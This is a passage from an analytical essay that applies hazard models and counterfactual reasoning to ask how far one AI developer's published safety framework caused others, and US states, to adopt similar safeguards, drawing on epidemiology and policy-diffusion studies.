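Eleven companies followed Anthropic in publishing a framework by the end of 2025, over 371 company-months, a hazard of 3 percent a month. Including even one practice that nobody copied, watched for the same period in the same nineteen companies, would add about 520 company-months without an adoption and lower the average hazard to 1.2 percent. The comparison could also suggest why some practices spread. Cost may explain more than the leader's prominence does, because both of OpenAI's promises would have been expensive to keep, while a framework can be cheap to publish.

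Practices that failed to spread are harder to find than those that spread, because companies rarely announce that they have decided against a rival's idea. Researchers can reduce the resulting bias toward successful practices by choosing which practices to study before looking at who adopted them, for example by taking every commitment in the leading developers' announcements from a given year. This also helps when pooling several practices, since a pool of only successful ones would have the same bias.

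### Studies of state AI laws

The closest existing work applies event-history models to American state laws on AI. Legislatures are in some respects better subjects than companies because they date their decisions precisely and keep records of failed bills.

*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) examines which states adopted AI laws from the late 2010s to 2022. Legislators introduced 181 relevant bills from 2018 to 2022 and enacted only 27. States were less likely to adopt a first AI law when unemployment and inflation were high, and more likely to do so if they had large economies. Weaker evidence suggests that states under full Democratic control were also more likely to adopt.

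Neighbors' adoptions had no detectable effect, but the estimate is very imprecise. In the main model, the coefficient is 0.86 with a standard error of 0.94, so having a neighbor with an AI law could have done anything from cutting the odds of adoption by more than half to multiplying them by fifteen. In a second model that lets states adopt repeatedly, the coefficient is −0.20.

The main model has 15 covariates and 266 state-years, but few adoptions. American University counts 14 states that passed AI laws between 2019 and 2022. If those are the same adopters, the model has more covariates than adoptions. Parinandi and colleagues also explain in a footnote that they dropped a covariate for whether a state had a unified legislature because it predicted adoption perfectly, a problem known as separation. Dropping it gave them finite estimates but may have removed one of the strongest predictors.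 Part of its effect could then appear in the coefficient for full Democratic control, which usually coincides with a unified legislature.

The inflation result has the same weakness as the advertising result in the tetracycline study. The covariate is the national inflation rate, and the data cover only a few years, so any other national change at the time inflation rose could have produced the same coefficient.

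Unlike earlier work, Bhargava and Soliman's *How Does Presidential Order on AI Regulation Affect States?* reports, as a preliminary result, that neighboring states' enactments significantly predict a state's own. Their longer record, described in UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, covers 1,116 bills from 2020 to 2025, of which 175 became law, in at least 40 states. The difference may be another case of estimates changing as adoptions accumulate. It may also come from different definitions of an AI law, or from a national surge in legislation that would look like neighbor influence in a model with weak controls for time.

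Other evidence on copying is mixed. *Policy Learning and the Diffusion of Autonomous Vehicle Policy* (Robles and Mallinson, 2024) combined a dyadic model with interviews and found substantial evidence that states learned from one another about self-driving cars, with help from intergovernmental organizations and companies. But *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, Kim's 2025 dissertation, compared the texts of more than 600 state AI bills and found that similar wording often came from legislators reintroducing their own bills or sending political signals. Bills rarely reused text from another state's earlier session, where copying from a leader should appear.

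*The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, by Khan, Akengin and colleagues, avoids pro-innovation bias by including bills that failed. It analyzes 1,419 bills from 2017 to 2026 in two stages. Referral to a specialist committee was the main barrier to a floor vote, while agreement between the parties mattered most for enactment. An analyst who saw only enacted laws would miss the first barrier. Companies may have similar stages, in which executives reject a practice that a safety team proposed, but outsiders see only what companies publish.

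The state record is still growing. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that by 1 July 2026, more than half the states had together enacted over 100 new AI laws that term. Narrower laws may be better to study than AI legislation as a whole, because the states that pass them are adopting roughly the same thing. In *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019-Present*, Ballotpedia counted 28 states with laws on political deepfakes in January 2026 and 46 with laws on sexually explicit ones. Both counts exceed the 20 adoptions at which Mallinson and Jansa's coefficients began to stabilize.

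## From a higher hazard to what would have happened without the actor

Suppose an analyst had plenty of adoptions and found that one developer's move doubled the others' hazard. That would still not show that the safeguard depended on that developer. The full argument has four premises:

1. Other organizations' hazard of adopting rose after the actor's move.
2. Nothing else explains the rise.
3. No other actor would have made a similar move.
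4. No later rule would have produced the practice anyway.

The conclusion is that without the actor, the safeguard would not have emerged.

### Objections and replies

The first-mover problem makes it hard to establish that the hazard rose. An analyst with a good measure of rivalry can address this by comparing the actor's closest rivals with more distant companies.

A common shock could also have caused the rise. Nobody can list every possible shock, but the same comparison rules out those that affected rivals and other companies equally. Direct evidence can sometimes settle a single case. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, notes that one observation rarely reveals what caused an outcome, though investigators can match a bullet to a gun. The equivalent here would be an internal memo that proposed a framework because Anthropic had one.

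Someone else might have gone first, such as OpenAI, which was developing its own framework within 37 days of Anthropic's policy. The best reply is that a company willing to follow may not be willing to lead. In a model by Braun and Gilardi (2006), in *Taking 'Galton's Problem' Seriously*, a government changes policy if

expected gain > C / p

where C is the cost of finding and introducing the new policy and p is the chance that the attempt succeeds. C is higher for the first adopter, which has no example to copy. Suppose writing a framework from scratch costs a company 4, adapting a rival's costs 1, and executives approve half of all such proposals. The company will lead only if it expects to gain more than 8, but will follow if it expects to gain more than 2. If every company but one expected to gain 5, none of them would move until that one did, and then they all would. Many eager followers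 are therefore not evidence that another leader was available.

California's SB 53 is the obvious objection to the claim that no later rule would have produced the practice, because it made frameworks compulsory for the largest developers in 2026. But without the companies' example, the law might have come later or required less. Even if it would have passed anyway, Anthropic could still have brought the practice forward by up to 27 months.

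A finite hazard ratio is also evidence against the premise that nobody else would have adopted the safeguard. A hazard can double only from a level above zero, so if the actor doubled it, some companies would have adopted the safeguard without the actor's example, and one of them would eventually have gone first. The ratio supports the weaker conclusion that without the actor, the safeguard would have come later or to fewer companies.

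### What a doubled hazard changes

If the hazard is a constant rate h per month, the chance that a company adopts within t months is

1 − e^(−ht)

Suppose twelve companies each have a hazard of 0.08 with a leader's example to follow and 0.04 without it, and that they decide independently of one another. Over 24 months, the answer depends on the question:

| Question | With the leader | Without the leader |
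|---|---|---|
| Would at least one company adopt? | Over 99.999% | 99.999% |
| Would most of them (seven or more) adopt? | 99.6% | 71% |
| Would a given company adopt? | 85% | 62% |

The leader makes almost no difference to whether anyone adopts, because even at the lower hazard the first of the twelve would adopt after about two months on average. The leader matters more to whether the practice reaches most of the industry and whether a particular company adopts it.

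If the leader doubled the hazard, 853 of 1,000 such companies would adopt within 24 months, compared with 617 without the leader. The difference is 236 companies, so 28 percent of the adoptions that would occur with the leader are attributable to it, not the half that a hazard ratio of 2 might suggest.

This figure estimates what *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) calls the *probability of necessity*, the chance that an event would not have happened without the cause, given that both occurred. The estimate is correct only if the leader's example discouraged no company from adopting. If it discouraged some, it must have persuaded more than 236 others to produce the same total number of adopters. It could have persuaded at most the 383 companies that would not have adopted without it, so the probability of necessity lies between 28 and 45 percent.

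*Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) distinguishes this question about the past from a forecast of what an action will do. A developer deciding whether to publish a framework would want to know that publishing it raises a rival's chance of adopting from 62 to 85 percent, whereas someone assigning credit for a rival's past adoption needs the 28 percent.

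Courts face a similar problem with diseases that have several causes. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean ruling about smoking and lung cancer, explains that if exposure more than doubles the probability of a disease, it was more likely than not the cause in a typical exposed patient. A ratio below two doesn't rule this out, because the calculation gives only a lower bound on the probability that exposure was the cause. In the example of the twelve companies, the hazard ratio is two, but the ratio of probabilities is only 1.4.

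The share of credit also shrinks as time passes, even though the hazard ratio stays at two:

| Months since the leader's move | Adopted with the leader | Adopted without the leader | Share of adopters that needed the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 38% | 21% | 44% |
| 24 | 85% | 62% | 28% |
| 60 | 99% | 91% | 8% |

After five years, nearly every company would have adopted the practice with or without the leader. How much credit the leader deserves then depends on how much the earlier start mattered. It could have mattered a great deal if a dangerous model would have appeared in the second year.

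### Causing an adoption and bringing it forward

Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, distinguish two kinds of case attributable to a cause. In an *excess case*, without the cause, the event would not have happened by the end of the study. In an *etiologic case*, without the cause, the event would not have happened when it did. Every excess case is also etiologic, but many etiologic cases would have happened a little later anyway.

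In the example, 28 percent of the adoptions within 24 months are excess cases, but the hazards do not determine how many are etiologic. If the leader's example halved the time that each company took to adopt, it brought every adoption forward. If it was a separate trigger, as likely to prompt adoption in any month as all the company's other reasons combined, it set off only half of the adoptions. Both versions produce a hazard of 0.08 with the leader's example and 0.04 without it.

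*Years of Life Lost due to exposure* shows the same problem with two pairs of twins, in which one twin of each pair is exposed to a hazard. Both twins in the first pair die during the study, the exposed one earlier, and both twins in the second pair survive. A Cox model fitted to these four people gives a hazard ratio of 1.4, which would mean that 29 percent of the deaths among exposed people were attributable to the exposure. But only one exposed twin died, and the exposure hastened that death.

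### When a backup leader stands ready

Suppose Alder and Birch are each drafting a framework in January. Alder publishes in March, and Birch is due to publish in May. Other companies have a monthly hazard of 0.04 until one of the two frameworks is public and 0.08 afterwards. Within 24 months of Alder's publication, 85 percent of them adopt.

Without Alder, the other companies would have waited two months longer for an example, and 84 percent would have adopted by the same date. Removing only Birch would have changed nothing, but without either, the figure would have been 62 percent. Removing Alder alone therefore lowers adoption by about one percentage point, although the two drafts together raised it by 24.

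This is *preemption*, in which one cause produces an effect before a backup cause can. Alder's framework did persuade the others, since it was the one they read. An analyst could correctly estimate that it doubled their hazard of adoption and still be wrong to conclude that they would not have adopted frameworks without Alder.

Adoption dates do not reliably show whether a backup existed. If Birch publishes in May as planned, it will look like Alder's first follower. If Birch drops its draft because Alder has already made the point, the record will not show that Birch was ready. OpenAI could have been a follower or a backup in 2023, and dated drafts would help show which it was.

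Backups are more common when the causes share an ingredient. In one of Gatto and Campbell's examples, each ingredient other than the exposure is present in 40 percent of people. If the exposure and the alternative cause work through separate ingredients, 6.4 percent of exposed people have everything both causes need, compared with 16 percent if the causes share an ingredient. METR's proposal may have been a shared ingredient, which would have made a replacement for Anthropic more likely than if Anthropic had invented the idea itself.

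### Eager companies leave the risk set first

*The Hazards of Hazard Ratios*, a 2010 commentary by the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán, argues that hazard ratios have a built-in selection effect. A cause that speeds up the event also changes who remains in the risk set, so the groups stop being comparable even if they were identical at the start.

Suppose 100 companies can see a leader's framework and 100 otherwise identical companies cannot. In each group, half the companies are eager to adopt a framework and half are reluctant. Without the leader's example, an eager company has a 20 percent chance of adopting one each quarter, and a reluctant company has a 2 percent chance. Seeing the example permanently doubles both chances.

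| Quarter | Hazard with the example | Hazard without it | Hazard ratio | Adopted so far with the example | Adopted so far without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 11% | 2.0 | 22 | 11 |
| 4 | 11% | 8.3% | 1.3 | 51 | 33 |
| 8 | 5.3% | 5.5% | 0.96 | 63 | 49 |

By the eighth quarter, the leader's example seems to discourage adoption slightly, even though it still doubles every company's chance of adopting. This is because almost all the eager companies that saw the example have already adopted, while several eager companies that didn't see it have not.

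Hernán's example was a trial of hormone therapy, in which the hazard ratio for the treated group was 1.81 in the first year but about 0.70 after six years, as if a harmful treatment had become protective. *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies* (Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2025) reexamined the trial and found that selection could produce reversals like this only if some participants had a hidden trait that raised their hazard by a factor of about fifteen or more. When fewer than 15 percent of participants had the event, even a trait that raised the hazard tenfold caused little distortion.

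That reassurance does not apply to AI developers, because twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories have adopted a framework. In one simulation by Abrahamowicz and colleagues, about 80 percent of participants had the event, and half had a trait that raised their hazard tenfold. A true doubling of the hazard then appeared as a hazard ratio of about 1.5 overall and 1.2 in the fourth year. Differences in eagerness to adopt a framework could easily produce a tenfold difference in hazard between a company whose founders fear catastrophe and one that mainly sells chips.

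Statisticians disagree about what this means for hazard ratios. Post, van den Heuvel and Putter (2022) show in *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized* that the same observed ratio can arise from any true causal ratio, depending on how people differ. Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026) reply in *How to interpret hazard ratios* that the ratio still measures a causal effect on a whole population, but shouldn't be read as the effect on each member. Both groups favor comparing probabilities at fixed times.

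For companies, those probabilities form an adoption curve, which shows the share of the original group that has adopted by each date. Dumas and Stensrud (2025), in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, explain that these curves avoid the selection effect because they do not depend on who is left. In the table, the curves correctly show 14 more adoptions after eight quarters with the example than without it. Common shocks can still distort the comparison, though. And if a study follows one leader that every company could see, it has no second group from which to draw the curve for companies without the example.

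### Simulating the record without the leader

The analyst can try to construct the missing curve from a fitted hazard model:

1. Fit the model to the actual record, including terms for the leader's example and for the number of other adopters.
2. Take the leader out of the data and set the term for its example to zero in every month.
3. Calculate each remaining company's hazard in the first month and draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each. A company adopts if its number is below its hazard.
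4. Update the number of adopters, recalculate the hazards for the next month, and continue to the end of the period.
5. Repeat the whole process thousands of times, then do the same with the leader left in, and compare the average adoption curves.

The yearly probabilities that Berry and Berry calculated resemble the third step. For a state with average finances in an election year, the chance of adopting a lottery was 4.2 percent if two neighbors had one and 2.4 percent if only one did. But removing New Hampshire's lottery would also have changed the chances that Vermont, Maine and Massachusetts adopted lotteries, and therefore the chances that their neighbors did. The fourth step accounts for these indirect effects.

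Small changes in the assumptions can have large effects when companies respond to one another. Braun and Gilardi discuss *threshold models*, in which each actor adopts once a certain number of others have. Suppose the first of twelve companies needs no earlier adopters, the second needs one, and so on up to the twelfth, which needs eleven. All twelve adopt, but without the first company, none of the others would have adopted. If each of the others needed one fewer earlier adopter, all eleven would have adopted without the first.

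The analyst must also decide what "without the leader" means. In one version, Anthropic exists but never publishes a policy. In another, nobody founds Anthropic, and the people who in fact founded it might have stayed at OpenAI and argued for a similar policy there.

An estimate of what would have happened without the leader depends mostly on an assumption about everything outside the model, namely that rivals, governments and advisers would have behaved as they did even if the leader had not moved. For the nineteen Seoul signatories other than Anthropic, the average hazard of publishing a framework was 1.4 percent a month until the end of January 2025 and 47 percent in February, which together imply the eleven adoptions that took place. The table shows how much the assumption matters by giving the average number of the nineteen that would have published by the end of February without Anthropic's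 policy, under different assumptions. The cases with no Paris deadline use the earlier months' hazard for February.

| Effect of Anthropic's example on the hazard before February 2025 | Paris deadline happens anyway | No Paris deadline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 4.3 |
| Doubled it | 10.0 | 2.3 |
| Raised it tenfold | 9.1 | 0.5 |

If governments would have set the deadline without Anthropic's policy, even a tenfold effect on other companies accounts for only about two frameworks. If they would not have, at least six more frameworks would be missing without the policy. The result therefore depends mainly on whether Anthropic's policy led to the Seoul promise.

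The answer is different for whether anyone else would have published by then. If Anthropic doubled the hazard and there was no deadline, the chance that at least one of the nineteen would have published without Anthropic was still 91 percent. If Anthropic raised the hazard tenfold, the chance was 38 percent.
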